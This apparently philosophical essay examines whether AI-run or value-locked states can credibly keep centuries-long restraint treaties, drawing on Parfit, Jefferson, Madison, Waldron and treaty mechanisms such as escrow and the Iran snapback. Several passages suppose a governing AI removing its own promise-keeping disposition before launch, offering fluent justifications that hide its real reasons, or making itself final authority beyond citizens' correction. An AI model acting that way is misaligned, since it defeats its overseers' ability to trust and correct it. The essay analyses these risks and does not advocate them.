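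In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit argues more generally that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Suppose you share a desert island with a man who keeps threatening to explode a bomb, and you protect yourself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that refusing would be rational, though he later revised his view. Parfit adds that being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement but may not help them when they have to keep it. Someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly would do best to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

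Parfit and Levy seem to be right about rationality, but B cares more about what A will do than about whether it is rational. Parfit discusses a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber sees no point in threatening him. Builders might likewise train an AI to keep promises without giving it a reason to. But they would have to guard against the manoeuvre that Parfit describes, because a governing AI that could edit itself or design its successor would have a reason to remove its own trustworthiness shortly before the launch. Locking its final aims would not remove that reason. The builders would have to prevent the AI from removing its disposition to keep promises, in itself or in a successor, and rank that disposition above its final aims.

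A treaty gives a state one reason for restraint that the toxin drinker lacks, because someone else has relied on the promise. Levy denies that the drinker has a moral obligation to himself to drink, but accepts that promises to other people normally create moral obligations. A state that cared about such obligations for their own sake would have a reason to hold back even with its engines ready.

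### What the partners have to know

None of this helps B unless it can tell a sincere promise from a false one. Wapner (2024) points out that Kavka's puzzle assumes a perfect reader of intentions, and puts the accuracy of today's lie detection at roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Suppose B has a test that recognises both sincere and insincere promises with probability $x$, and B races whenever the test indicates a lie. A sincere A can expect $50x + 30(1-x)$, and an insincere one $30x + 90(1-x)$. Sincerity pays better only if

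$$30 + 20x > 90 - 60x$$

which requires $x$ to be above 0.75, right in the middle of Wapner's range.

AI systems may eventually be easier to read than people. Finnveden and colleagues describe how testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of the same digital mind, some in stressful settings and some in relaxed ones, while monitoring its internal activity for signs of lying. But B would have to learn a good deal more than whether one system was sincere:

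- The lock exists in the systems that B knows about.
- A has no other powerful systems, such as one in a secret data centre.
- Nobody has removed the lock since the last inspection.
- The locked values are ones that B can live with.

Patell and Guest consider close equivalents of the first three very hard to verify. A state will want to hide how its AI works so that rivals cannot copy it, and it is harder to prove that something does not exist than that it does. If B is 90 per cent sure of each of the four, and they are independent, it can be only 66 per cent sure of them all. B also has to keep checking, because a 0.1 per cent chance each year that somebody secretly removes the lock becomes a 63 per cent chance over a thousand years.

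Patell and Guest suggest that a government could adopt a public procedure for changing the written specification of its AI's behaviour, audit any removal of its guarantees, and restrict access to versions without them. These rules would make it harder and more embarrassing to remove the guarantees secretly, but a government that wanted to cheat would also control the auditors.

Good behaviour is very little evidence of what a state's locked values are. A long record of restraint gives some reassurance about a series of elected governments, but among states with locked values, a patient expansionist and a sincere friend behave the same way until the engines are ready. If B starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that A is an expansionist, that suspicion should be unchanged after a century of perfect compliance.

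#### When verification brings bad news

Suppose B discovers that A's elected government is hostile and would launch as soon as it could, but that the engines won't be ready until after three more elections. If each election has an even chance of replacing the hostile government with one that would keep the promise for good, there is a one-in-eight chance that A will still be hostile when the engines are ready. B can tolerate an even chance of betrayal, so it waits.

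If A is an AI-run state and inspectors verify that its builders have locked in the same hostile aims, the chance that A stays hostile is 100 per cent and B races today. Schub's reason for patience, that the next leader may be milder, no longer applies. B would have been more willing to wait if the inspection had left it unsure. A hostile polity therefore has a strong reason to keep inspectors away from its values. Its partners should take a refusal as a warning but not proof, because a friendly polity might also refuse in order to protect its military secrets.

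### When nobody can change the terms

Locking in a treaty can harm even friendly partners, because its drafters cannot foresee everything it will have to cover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the discoveries of the century after 1925 arrive within a decade. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb early in 1927, so an arms treaty signed in 1925 would have been badly out of date within two years. Similarly, a ban on launches beyond the solar system might turn out to prohibit a mission that every signatory needed, such as one to deflect an object heading for Earth.

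Governments that can change their minds can repair such mistakes, as the members of the Antarctic Treaty did when they banned mining. A state locked into the old terms could not have agreed to the ban, and if amendments had required unanimity, it would have blocked the ban for everyone. Its partners would then have had to obey a bad rule or break their word.

A lock on promise-keeping is less of an obstacle to renegotiation, because someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. The state could accept new terms once all its partners agreed. A state with locked final aims can also renegotiate, but only in directions that suit those aims, and its partners cannot persuade it that the aims themselves are mistaken. This may give it an unfair advantage, because its partners could be left to make every compromise. If they know it can never concede a point, they must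 either concede it themselves or lose the agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Patell and Guest quote, observed that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself.

A long reflection also has to end, since its purpose is to let humanity decide what to do next. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of their values might protect the conditions for deliberation against everything except the results of that deliberation. The lock would then need a way to be released, and somebody would have to judge when the deliberation had finished. If each governing AI judged for itself, an expansionist one might declare it finished too early. If a council of signatories decided, its members would change as other officials do, and the danger of new decision-makers would return. The council is probably still the safer choice, because an impatient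 government would have to win over several others before it could launch.

### When a locked polity is the better partner

Restraint is easiest to secure when a polity's final aims already favour it, as they did for A's founding government in the earlier example, which preferred waiting to a unilateral grab. If its builders had locked in those aims, A would have kept the promise even with superior engines, though perhaps not if an outsider had been about to launch. If the polity's aims were more acquisitive, its builders would also have to lock in a disposition to keep promises. In either case, the partners would need to be able to release the polity from its promise by consent, and all parties would need to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency and who decides that one has arisen.

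Whether such a polity is a better partner than an elected government depends on how well others can verify the lock and how long the promise has to last. Suppose B is 66 per cent sure that A's lock is sound and friendly, that the lock has a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of secret removal, and that any failure of the lock leads to a breach. An elected government with a 2 per cent risk of breach every eight years would be the safer partner for any promise shorter than about 280 years. In the earlier example, where the lock was certain to hold, the figure was 42 years.

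## What binding later governments costs in legitimacy

A sound lock might keep a promise of restraint for centuries, long after the people who agreed to it had died. Whether later generations have any duty to comply is a question of political legitimacy, which means the right to rule. Legitimacy is different from stability or popularity. A dictatorship can last for decades without it because people are afraid, and an unpopular prime minister usually keeps it until the next election. Legitimacy also differs from the effective control that Taft looked for in Costa Rica. Tinoco could bind the country because he controlled it, whether or not he had the right to rule it.

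### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, argued in a letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that one generation has no right to bind the next because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". By this he meant that the living may use the earth and take what it produces but do not own it. A dead man's land may still carry his debts, but only because his society has a law that allows it. When a whole generation dies, no larger society exists above it and its heirs to make such a law. Jefferson concluded that generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

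Jefferson then worked out how long a generation's decisions could last. If everyone turned 21 on the same day and died 34 years later, they could bind themselves for 34 years on the first day but for only one year at the age of 54. But people die and come of age all the time, so he took the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths and imagined a society with that many births a year. It would have 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Since most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be dead after that, he thought debts, laws and constitutions should all lapse after 19 years.

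One of Jefferson's examples is a loan from Genoa on which France pays no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝ per cent a year forever. A 5 per cent loan would cost almost exactly the same if the unpaid interest compounded for 19 years, so the lenders lose nothing by waiting. The borrowers can squander the money and leave the whole debt to their children, who in Jefferson's view owe nothing.

Jefferson expected the objection that later generations are free anyway, since they can repeal whatever they dislike. He replied that unequal representation, bribery and faction make repeal much harder than it sounds. A deadlocked legislature lets a law with an expiry date lapse but leaves a permanent law in force, because supporters must act to renew the one and opponents must act to repeal the other. Under Jefferson's 19-year limit, a promise to keep a long reflection going for a thousand years would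 need 52 renewals. Even if each had a 98 per cent chance of passing, the chance that all of them would pass is only 35 per cent.

The term also depends on how long people live. In a society of constant size where everyone died at 80, half the adults would be dead in about 30 years. If nobody aged, as MacAskill thinks may become possible after AGI, the term might never end, and people could remain bound by agreements they had made and later came to hate.

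### What the living owe

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was great but did not fit human affairs. He divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing promises that the legislature cannot withdraw at will, and ordinary laws. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk leaving the country without a government. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse too. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people would fight over what should replace the old rules.

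A restraint commitment belongs in the middle category, where Madison objected to the theory as well as to its practical effects. He argued that the living have title only to the earth in its natural state, and that they also inherit what the dead have built. Debt that paid for repelling an invader also benefits people who were not yet born, so they can fairly help repay it. His test was that the burdens one generation passes on should not exceed the benefits.

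With the payoffs used earlier, State A's promise to State B passes Madison's test. Because B waited, A's later citizens can take 90, which is 60 more than the 30 a race would have left them. Keeping the promise gives them 50, so they give up 40 of that advantage. If an outsider is about to launch, the promise no longer passes Madison's test, just as it no longer has support under Gauthier's rule.

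Madison's other objection was about consent. Even majority rule rests on an agreement that everyone must at some point have accepted, he wrote, so a person who comes of age later has to accept it too. Either each newcomer consents expressly or society infers consent from the absence of open dissent. Jefferson's rule limits how many people live under laws they never voted on, but his own figures support Madison's objection. In Jefferson's imaginary society, 18,675 people turn 21 every year, so a year after a vote about 5 per cent of adults have had no say in it. By the time the law lapses, half have had none.

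Edmund Burke and Thomas Paine soon had the same dispute in public. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke pointed out that the English Parliament had submitted to William and Mary a century earlier on behalf of its members' "heirs and posterities for ever". He saw society as a partnership of the dead, the living and the unborn, which no single generation may dissolve as it pleases. Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that Parliament could bind itself and the people it represented, but had no more authority over posterity than posterity had over it. Yet he did not want old laws to lapse. He argued that they stay in force because the living could repeal them and, by not doing so, consent to them.

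Paine and Madison therefore reached much the same view of inherited laws from opposite political directions. Their view supports a treaty that a later government can leave, but not one that nobody can leave, because people's failure to repeal a law shows consent only if they could have repealed it.

### Ulysses and the rowers

Modern defenders of constitutions have tried to show that a society that limits its own future choices is still governing itself. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Stephen Holmes (1988) asks how a constitution can rest on the consent of the governed and also pre-empt their later consent. As Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, part of Holmes's answer is that a crowd of individuals cannot decide anything together until it has a procedure for deciding. No decision will hold if that procedure is always open to challenge, so founders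 who protect it from easy revision let later generations act at all.

The usual comparison is with Ulysses, who wanted to hear the sirens but knew their song would make him swim to his death. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship was past. The ropes served his real wishes, and a constitution might in the same way protect a people's considered wishes from moments of panic or greed.

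Jon Elster's earlier work popularised the comparison between a government binding itself and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdraws it. He credits the change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and points out that Ulysses restrained others too, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. If a party expects to lose the next election and signs a treaty its opponents cannot escape, it is mostly binding its opponents.

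The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known attack on the comparison. Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, calls taking part in making the laws "the right of rights", and he sees no good reason for one generation to take it from another. Kis sets out two differences that Waldron finds between Ulysses and a society:

- Ulysses sane is a better judge than Ulysses enchanted. When a later majority disagrees with the founders, both sides may be calm and honest, and neither has a better claim to speak for the real will of the people.
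- The crew follows an exact order. Judges who apply a broad constitutional principle have to use their own judgement, so the people have handed over part of the decision.

Waldron adds that panics pass quickly, so a rule that delays decisions would be enough to deal with them and would leave the majority in charge.

Both objections apply to a long reflection. If A's voters come to believe that settling the stars is a duty, they have not given in to temptation but reached a conclusion about a hard moral question, which is what the reflection was for. And a governing AI cannot simply enforce the promise not to settle, because it has to interpret it, as a judge would, when deciding whether something like a self-repairing telescope counts as settlement.

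Kis accepts both differences but not the conclusion. He argues that some procedures are more likely than others to lead to good decisions even if everyone involved is sane, and that a people can have reason to commit itself to the better ones. He also points out that Waldron's objections would count against elected parliaments. Members of parliament are a tiny minority, often disagree with most voters and are supposed to use their own judgement. If a people can still govern itself through them, judges with limited powers need not threaten self-government either. Another defender, the legal philosopher Wil Waluchow, sees considerable truth in the Ulysses comparison even though people disagree deeply about what particular rights require.

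Kis's reply works rather well for irreversible steps. A society that wrongly waits can launch later, usually with little lost, but a wrong launch cannot be undone, so a procedure that favours waiting should make fewer grave mistakes. But the reply depends on citizens keeping final control of their officials. Kis borrows from Ronald Dworkin the idea that in a self-governing community the citizens "rule their officials, in the final analysis", and he looks for ways to keep control of officials who do not take detailed orders. His defence covers a court or a parliament that answers to the people, but not an official whom nobody can overrule.

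### Who may release a promiser who has changed

Waldron's first objection assumes that the founders and the later majority are different people. Sometimes they are the same people with different values, as they would be if the population had stopped ageing. Derek Parfit invented a case that fits this situation better than the story of Ulysses does.

Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he suspects that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to agree. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as dead and of her middle-aged husband as someone else. In middle age he asks for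 her consent. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe that she is still bound by her promise, because the man who could release her no longer exists.

This depends on Parfit's theory of personal identity. An overlapping chain of memories, aims and traits connects a man of fifty to himself at twenty, and that connection can be strong or weak. When it is weak enough, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

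Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the case breaks one of Parfit's own rules. If only the self who received a promise can release someone from it, then for the same reason a self can bind only itself. The young man therefore has no right to give away land that his later self will inherit. Beck adds that twenty years would change the wife as well, so she may no longer owe anything either. And the husband has presumably kept many of his memories and habits, which should leave him at least some right to release her from her promise.

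The founders of a value-locked state are in the young man's position. Later citizens inherit the estate, and the governing AI has the wife's role, with orders to refuse if they ask for a change. An AI that never changed would answer Beck's second complaint, since it would be the same self that gave its word, but not the first, because the founders would still be disposing of something that belonged to others.

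Parfit's story differs from most treaties because the young man promised the peasants nothing. If he had promised them the land, they could have held him to it at fifty, whatever he then believed, or released him from it. When a locked polity, A, signs a restraint agreement with B, it has two separate commitments. The founders' instruction to their AI concerns A's own citizens, and the citizens now alive seem the right people to cancel it. Only B can cancel the promise made to B. If A's values change, its citizens have a good reason to ask B for release, but no right to release themselves.

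B's people will have changed too by then. Parfit suggests that individuals can deal with this by making a promise to a person and to all of that person's later selves. A treaty does much the same because it is owed to a state, which outlives its governments. But on Beck's reading of Parfit, no wording can bind the promiser's own later selves. A's distant descendants would then have a weaker obligation than the signatories had, though perhaps still some obligation. They still benefit from B's patience, and Madison thought such benefits were reason enough to inherit a debt.

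### What changes when an AI does the ruling

In each of these human cases, citizens could ultimately dismiss the judges, amend the constitution or start a revolution. AI rule could preserve those powers. A parliament might have an AI administer a treaty but keep the right to switch it off, which would make the AI's role similar to a civil servant's. Legitimacy suffers much more if citizens cannot remove the AI, cannot understand it, or face surveillance and force meant to stop them from trying to replace it.

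#### Rulers that citizens cannot remove or understand

The usual argument for AI rule, that it would make better decisions, may not establish its legitimacy. According to the philosopher David Estlund, Waldron denies that legitimacy can rest on any tendency of decisions to be good or just, because reasonable people disagree so widely about what is good and just. Even someone who doesn't go as far as Waldron can doubt the argument, since a surgeon may know exactly which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it without permission.

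The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit the decisions that affect people. He worries that such systems will leave people less and less able to take part in public decisions or to follow how officials reach them, even if the results improve. Good results make the problem harder to fix, because insisting on human involvement would mean accepting worse decisions.

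The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who hold power must be able to explain how they use it. They owe this explanation to the whole community as well as to whoever lost a benefit or a court case, because the community has to judge whether the power is legitimate and whether its holder is acting within their authority. A governing AI could write a fluent justification for any decision, but citizens would need to know that it described the AI's real reasons. Researchers cannot yet reliably read those reasons from a model's weights.

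A restraint agreement makes this more serious. Suppose the AI tells its citizens that they may not build a fleet because a rival would probably respond by launching first. The citizens cannot inspect the rival's shipyards, and the AI may have to keep its intelligence about the rival secret. An elected government asks for the same kind of trust, but voters who come to doubt it can replace it and let a new cabinet read the files.

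#### No lawful way out

A full lock also removes the legal route to change. Most constitutions contain an amendment procedure, and even a demanding one gives opponents something to work towards. Under a full lock, a citizen who thinks the founders were wrong can only obey or rebel, and rebellion would probably fail against AI police and soldiers.

Binding later governments undermines the argument from tacit consent. Madison inferred assent from the absence of dissent, and Paine inferred it from the failure to repeal. But a law that cannot be repealed stays in force whether everyone is content or 90 per cent are desperate for change.

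#### Dissent as a threat to stability

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant institution could survive by watching other people closely enough to stop weapons of mass destruction, the rise of an equally powerful institution, and attempts to leave its territory by settling empty parts of space. Once private groups can build starships, any government that bans settlement has to watch for such attempts, which includes inspecting shipyards. These inspections are no more sinister in principle than inspecting a factory for nerve gas.

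Locking in a state's values would also require stopping people from peacefully gathering the power to change the AI's aims, which in practice could mean treating an opposition party as a security risk. The most useful distinction is probably between banning an unauthorised launch and banning a campaign to repeal the launch ban. A government can still be legitimate if it bans unauthorised launches, but banning the campaign treats its citizens' opinions as a threat to the constitution.

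In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks a dictatorship after AGI would be much more likely to have its population's sincere support than their secret hatred, as people often imagine, because it would have designed them to support it. Such a regime would not need surveillance. It would be about as stable and popular as a government can be, which shows that neither stability nor popularity gives a government the right to rule. Every society shapes its children, and no sharp line separates patriotic schooling from designing minds. But pupils can grow up to reject what their school taught them, and people's consent does little to justify a ruler who has made it impossible for them to refuse.

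### What restraint protects

These objections seem to count against any promise meant to outlast the government that made it. There are two good replies, but both are better arguments for restraint than for locking later governments into it.

The first is that restraint protects the choices of later people. If A's present voters launch, they settle who owns the nearest star systems, and no later election can reverse it. Jefferson's principle then favours the treaty, because forbidding a launch leaves later people able to choose whether to launch. Someone with a usufruct may pick the fruit but may not cut down the orchard, and Jefferson himself warned that a man who could burden his land for ever might consume the income of several generations in one lifetime.

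The reply covers only irreversible steps, and it weakens if waiting also destroys something. The galaxies that drift out of reach each year are a small loss, but in the earlier example of the benevolent state, ten million people were expected to die each year of waiting, and they would have had no further choices to protect. The reply also doesn't justify locking in the state's other aims, because wanting to protect later people's freedom to decide about the stars gives a founder no reason to decide their family law.

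The second reply is that a breach harms people outside the state, who never agreed to it and could not vote on it. B's citizens gave up their chance to race because they trusted A. When A's voters choose a government that will launch, they are deciding what happens to B's share as well as their own, and a majority in one country has no right to do that to another. Jefferson's comparison between generations and independent nations doesn't help A, because independent nations can have substantial obligations to each other. The legal rule that a treaty binds the state through changes of government has the same moral basis.

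B's claim supports keeping the promise until B agrees to release A, or at least until A has given fair warning and B can protect itself, but it does not give B's government a permanent veto over future generations in A. If B refused every request for release, however reasonable, for a thousand years, A's citizens would have a complaint much like Jefferson's about the Genoese lenders. A promise this long probably needs some way to appeal against an unreasonable refusal.

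### Locking in the middle of a reflection

A long reflection is meant to let humanity change its mind, so somebody must keep the ban on irreversible steps in place while opinions about everything else change. This is possible in principle, since a country can keep its voting rules for two centuries while its voters change their views about slavery, religion and the role of women.

Binding later governments becomes harder to justify when the AI enforcer's values are fixed and the citizens' values can change. At first their values would match. After five hundred years of moral argument, the citizens might have come to believe that animals have rights, or that it is wrong to leave distant planets lifeless, while the AI still understood the treaty as its builders did. The more progress the citizens made in their moral thinking, the stranger the AI protecting that process would seem to them.

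MacAskill raises a further concern, based on Max Planck's suggestion that science advances mainly because the supporters of old theories die. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on new people who grow up without too much pressure to agree with their elders. Death and replacement are also what make human governments unreliable partners, so a state that got rid of both might keep its promises better but make much less moral progress.

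In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues describe a gentler path, in which a society first stabilizes only its basic conditions and then deliberates for hundreds of years. As people became surer of their values, they would become less likely to depart from them, so those values could become highly stable without anyone deciding to lock them in. They mention Ord's long reflection as the version in which all of humanity takes part, but warn that a small group in power could follow the same path.

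Their definition of lock-in, as they admit, does not distinguish a rash ruler who makes his first guess permanent from a thoughtful society that has stopped changing its mind but still could. The difference may not matter to a rival who only wants to predict behaviour. It is decisive for legitimacy, because the members of the thoughtful society renew their consent every day by keeping to a course they could change.

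#### Stability against everything except a vote

The same paper's compromise is stability against everything except endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. This would rule out coups, hacking and accidental drift, none of which has any claim to be the will of the people. Suppose that every eight years a state faces a 2 per cent risk that voters will elect a government that breaks the promise, and a further 1 per cent risk of a coup or of drift in its AI. Removing the risk of a coup or drift raises the chance that the promise will last a century from about 69 to 78 per cent, with almost no loss of consent, but most of the danger remains because it comes from the voters.

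The compromise also shifts the dispute to what counts as an endorsed source. Voting is clear enough today, but MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems. If they can vote and copy themselves, a faction could win a referendum by making more voters. If they can't vote, most of the minds in the country may have no say. The founders would have to decide in advance who can vote or leave that to a later vote, and somebody would then have to decide who could take part in that one.

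"Moral reflection" is even vaguer, and more dangerous as a source of authority. An AI that acts whenever it judges that proper reflection would support a change has made itself the final authority. Voting is safer because outsiders can count votes but cannot easily check whether somebody has reflected well. A sensible rule would let reflection influence the AI only through what it persuades citizens to vote for.

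### Repeal, entrenchment or a lock

A state can hold its promise of restraint in three ways. Under ordinary repeal, any new majority can drop it. Under entrenchment, the promise can still be repealed, but less easily than an ordinary law, for instance because repeal needs a two-thirds vote or the approval of two successive governments. Under a full lock, nobody can drop it. In terms of consent, entrenchment is much closer to ordinary repeal than to a full lock.

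*The Paradox of Omnipotence* (2005) describes two opposite errors that governments have to avoid, undercommitment and overcommitment. Ordinary repeal leads to undercommitment. In the earlier example, each change of government carried a 2 per cent risk of breaking a single state's promise, which left the promise with an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Suppose instead that two successive governments must both vote for repeal. If each government's views are independent of the last one's, a signatory's chance of staying in for a thousand years rises to about 95 per cent. More realistically, the movement that won one election may well win the next. If a government that wants to leave has an even chance of being followed by another that does, the signatory's chance of staying in is about 29 per cent. The chance that ten signatories with this rule would all stay in for a thousand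 years is about 60 per cent in the first case and almost zero in the second. Waldron should have little objection to such a rule, since it delays the majority without overruling it.

A full lock does better than either if it works, since elections can no longer end the promise. But it leads to overcommitment. In its chapter on constitutions, *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza's praise for the Persians, whose kings could not repeal an established law. Spinoza's source, the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, is a story about the harm such a rule can do. Jealous officials persuade King Darius to forbid all prayers except to himself for thirty days, and then catch Daniel praying. The king tries until sunset to save him, but finds no way around the law and has him thrown to the lions. Daniel survives only because of a miracle.

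How much the ability to correct mistakes is worth depends on how often a society makes new ones. Suppose the founders have a 10 per cent chance of choosing the wrong rule. In a locked state that chance stays at 10 per cent for ever. In an open one, suppose that each century people put right half of the wrong rules but replace a fraction $x$ of the good ones with bad ones. In the long run, the chance that the rule is wrong settles at

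$$\frac{x}{x + 0.5}$$

If $x$ is 1 per cent, the open state is wrong about 2 per cent of the time, far less often than the locked one. The two do equally well when $x$ is about 5.6 per cent. A risk of 2 per cent at every change of government comes to 22 per cent a century, and at that level the locked state would be right more often. Judging by these numbers, which are all invented, openness seems to be better only if something slows down bad changes, which is the purpose of entrenchment.

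The calculation works for rules that a society can restore after a lapse. Where a single lapse can't be undone, as with a launch, the calculation understates the risk of letting later governments change the rule. This is a reason to make a ban on irreversible steps harder to repeal than anything else in the constitution, and to leave other matters to ordinary votes.

| | Chance that elections spare the promise for 1,000 years (one state) | Consent of later citizens | Correction of error |
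|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeal | 8% | A majority can withdraw it at any time | Quick, but good rules go as easily as bad ones |
| Entrenchment (two governments must agree) | About 29% to 95% | A patient majority can withdraw it | Slow |
| Full lock | 100% if the lock holds | Nobody can withdraw it | None, unless the founders allowed for it |

On these figures, entrenchment looks like the best of the three options for a single state. It gives up some reliability, but later citizens keep the power to undo the promise, so their silence can count as consent. The case for a lock is strongest when many signatories must all keep a promise for a very long time, but that is also when it would bind the most people who never made the promise.

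A lock that expires would avoid part of this difficulty. MacAskill thinks some treaties enforced by AI would benefit both sides without having to last indefinitely, and even Jefferson accepted that a generation may bind itself for 19 years. Most people under such a lock would have had a chance to vote on it, and their children could decline to renew it. But in the story of A and B, A's engines arrive after 20 years, one year after a 19-year lock would expire. A would have to renew the lock before then, while it still had something to gain from B's patience.

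## Agreements that can survive a change of government

Entrenchment protects a promise inside one state. The other signatories can protect it further through the terms of the agreement, while leaving every later government free to change its values. In the earlier model of preventive war, B waits as long as the chance of a successor that would break the promise is at most $c/V_B$, B's loss from fighting now divided by its loss from a breach. An agreement can make such successors less likely, increase the penalty they face for a breach, or reduce the harm to everyone else. Patell and Guest expect any single measure to be too weak to reassure a rival, but think that several together might be enough.

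### Making hostile successors rarer

A government that needs its opponents' votes to ratify an agreement has to offer terms they can accept, and politicians who voted for the agreement will find it awkward to campaign against it later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had that kind of support, but a president could still end it alone, so the rules for leaving matter as much as the vote to join. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) refers to 39 countries where the legislature must approve withdrawal from at least some treaties. Kosovo's constitution requires the same procedure for leaving an agreement as for ratifying it. In 2017 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that ministers could not start leaving the European Union without Parliament's authority, though Parliament gave it within two months.

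A successor government determined to leave an agreement can send a notice of withdrawal even if domestic law forbids it. A head of government or foreign minister can sign the notice without proving they have the authority, and other states normally assume that domestic law allows it. South Africa's government had already sent notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court when the country's judges blocked the exit, and it could revoke the notice only because the withdrawal had not yet taken effect. Signatories could prevent this by agreeing that a notice is valid only if it comes with a certified vote of the legislature.

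A state can also write its restraint into domestic law, which may stay in force after the state leaves the treaty. Nauru's government ended an agreement that let Australia's High Court hear appeals from Nauru's courts, but Helfer cites an argument that the law implementing it still applied. Such laws can leave loopholes if they are worded too narrowly. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill that would have required American presidents to consult Congress before significant combat, defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Weapons developed with AI might carry out a first strike without meeting either condition. A hostile government would look for the same kind of loophole in a settlement ban that mentioned only crewed ships.

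Neither votes nor laws will protect the agreement for long if half the country wants it gone. The agreement could send money for telescopes, asteroid mining and bases within the solar system to the firms and towns that would gain most from settlement, so that they would lose income if A withdrew. But a hostile government could redirect the money to its friends, and the payments would do little to win over voters who see settlement as a duty.

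Each new government could also publicly reaffirm the agreement, perhaps within its first hundred days. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy helps with type shifts because it refreshes old assurances, though they warn that private assurances are easy to give insincerely. A public one is slightly more credible, since a leader who later breaks it cannot blame a predecessor. An expansionist waiting for better engines would readily sign, so reaffirmation is mostly useful for identifying opponents who are honest about their opposition. The agreement should stay in force even if a government refuses to reaffirm it, because otherwise a hostile government could end it by saying nothing.

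A large gain in strength would weaken all four measures, because it changes what voters and legislators stand to win. Legislators who block a withdrawal that would start a wasteful race may allow one when victory looks certain.

### Making a breach cost more

Formal penalties are uncommon in security agreements. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book on treaty design by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, reports on a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations. Almost half of the economics and human rights treaties contain formal punishment provisions, but the share is much lower for security and environmental treaties. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes omit such provisions deliberately, as they did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unwritten penalties have a weakness here because they depend on whoever governs the other states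 at the time of a breach, and those governments will have changed too.

#### Assets in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a state's assets and returns them only if the state keeps its word. In the original example, A got 50 by keeping its promise and 90 by breaking it. If A had deposited assets worth 45, losing them would reduce its gain from breaking the promise to 45, so even a greedy government would keep the promise.

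This works only while the third party still has the deposit. If A gets it back on a fixed date, A can wait until then to launch. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit, because a state could keep a large number of them in a country it does not control and still use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The third party could also hold the deposit for some years after A gains its advantage, which would give A's rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

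A patient successor could build replacement chips at home until it no longer needed the ones abroad. A much stronger state could take its deposit back by force, though it would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. Economic growth is probably the harder problem. If A becomes so rich that its government values the deposit at 20 instead of 45, a breach brings 70, so A launches. Patell and Guest propose deposits that grow with the economy, or historical treasures, which AI could not make more abundant.

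#### The snapback

The best-known automatic penalty comes from the Iran nuclear deal. Under Resolution 2231, which the United Nations Security Council passed in 2015, a state in the deal could bring back earlier United Nations sanctions if it believed Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The dispute first went to a joint commission for up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report (2025). If the dispute remained unresolved, the complaining state could notify the Council, and the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

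The arms control analyst Kelsey Davenport explains the purpose of the snapback in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025). Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, but under the snapback a veto could only block the resolution that would have prevented the sanctions from returning. The penalty therefore did not depend on what later governments in Moscow or Beijing wanted.

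Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process in August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, with four votes in favour (Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan), nine against and two abstentions (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions returned eight days later over the objections of Russia and China, which had accepted the mechanism ten years earlier.

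The snapback still had serious gaps. It could be used only against Iran, so it did nothing to stop an American president from leaving the deal. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, the Council's president refused because the country no longer took part in the deal. The snapback was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, which pushed the three European governments to use it before then. They had offered to extend it by six months in return for new talks and more openness about Iran's nuclear programme. Davenport expected the restored sanctions to have little economic effect, partly because American sanctions had already ended most of the trade that the deal allowed. She also warned that Russia and China might not enforce the restored sanctions.

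A snapback in a restraint agreement would have to apply to every signatory. Even then, a successor planning a breach could stockpile supplies and find trading partners willing to ignore the sanctions, and a state that had become far stronger might not need the trade. Patell and Guest imagine a more drastic version, a switch that cuts power to a state's military data centres as soon as sensors detect that it has launched a first strike. If nobody could override the switch, a powerful state could not avoid the penalty by negotiating, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

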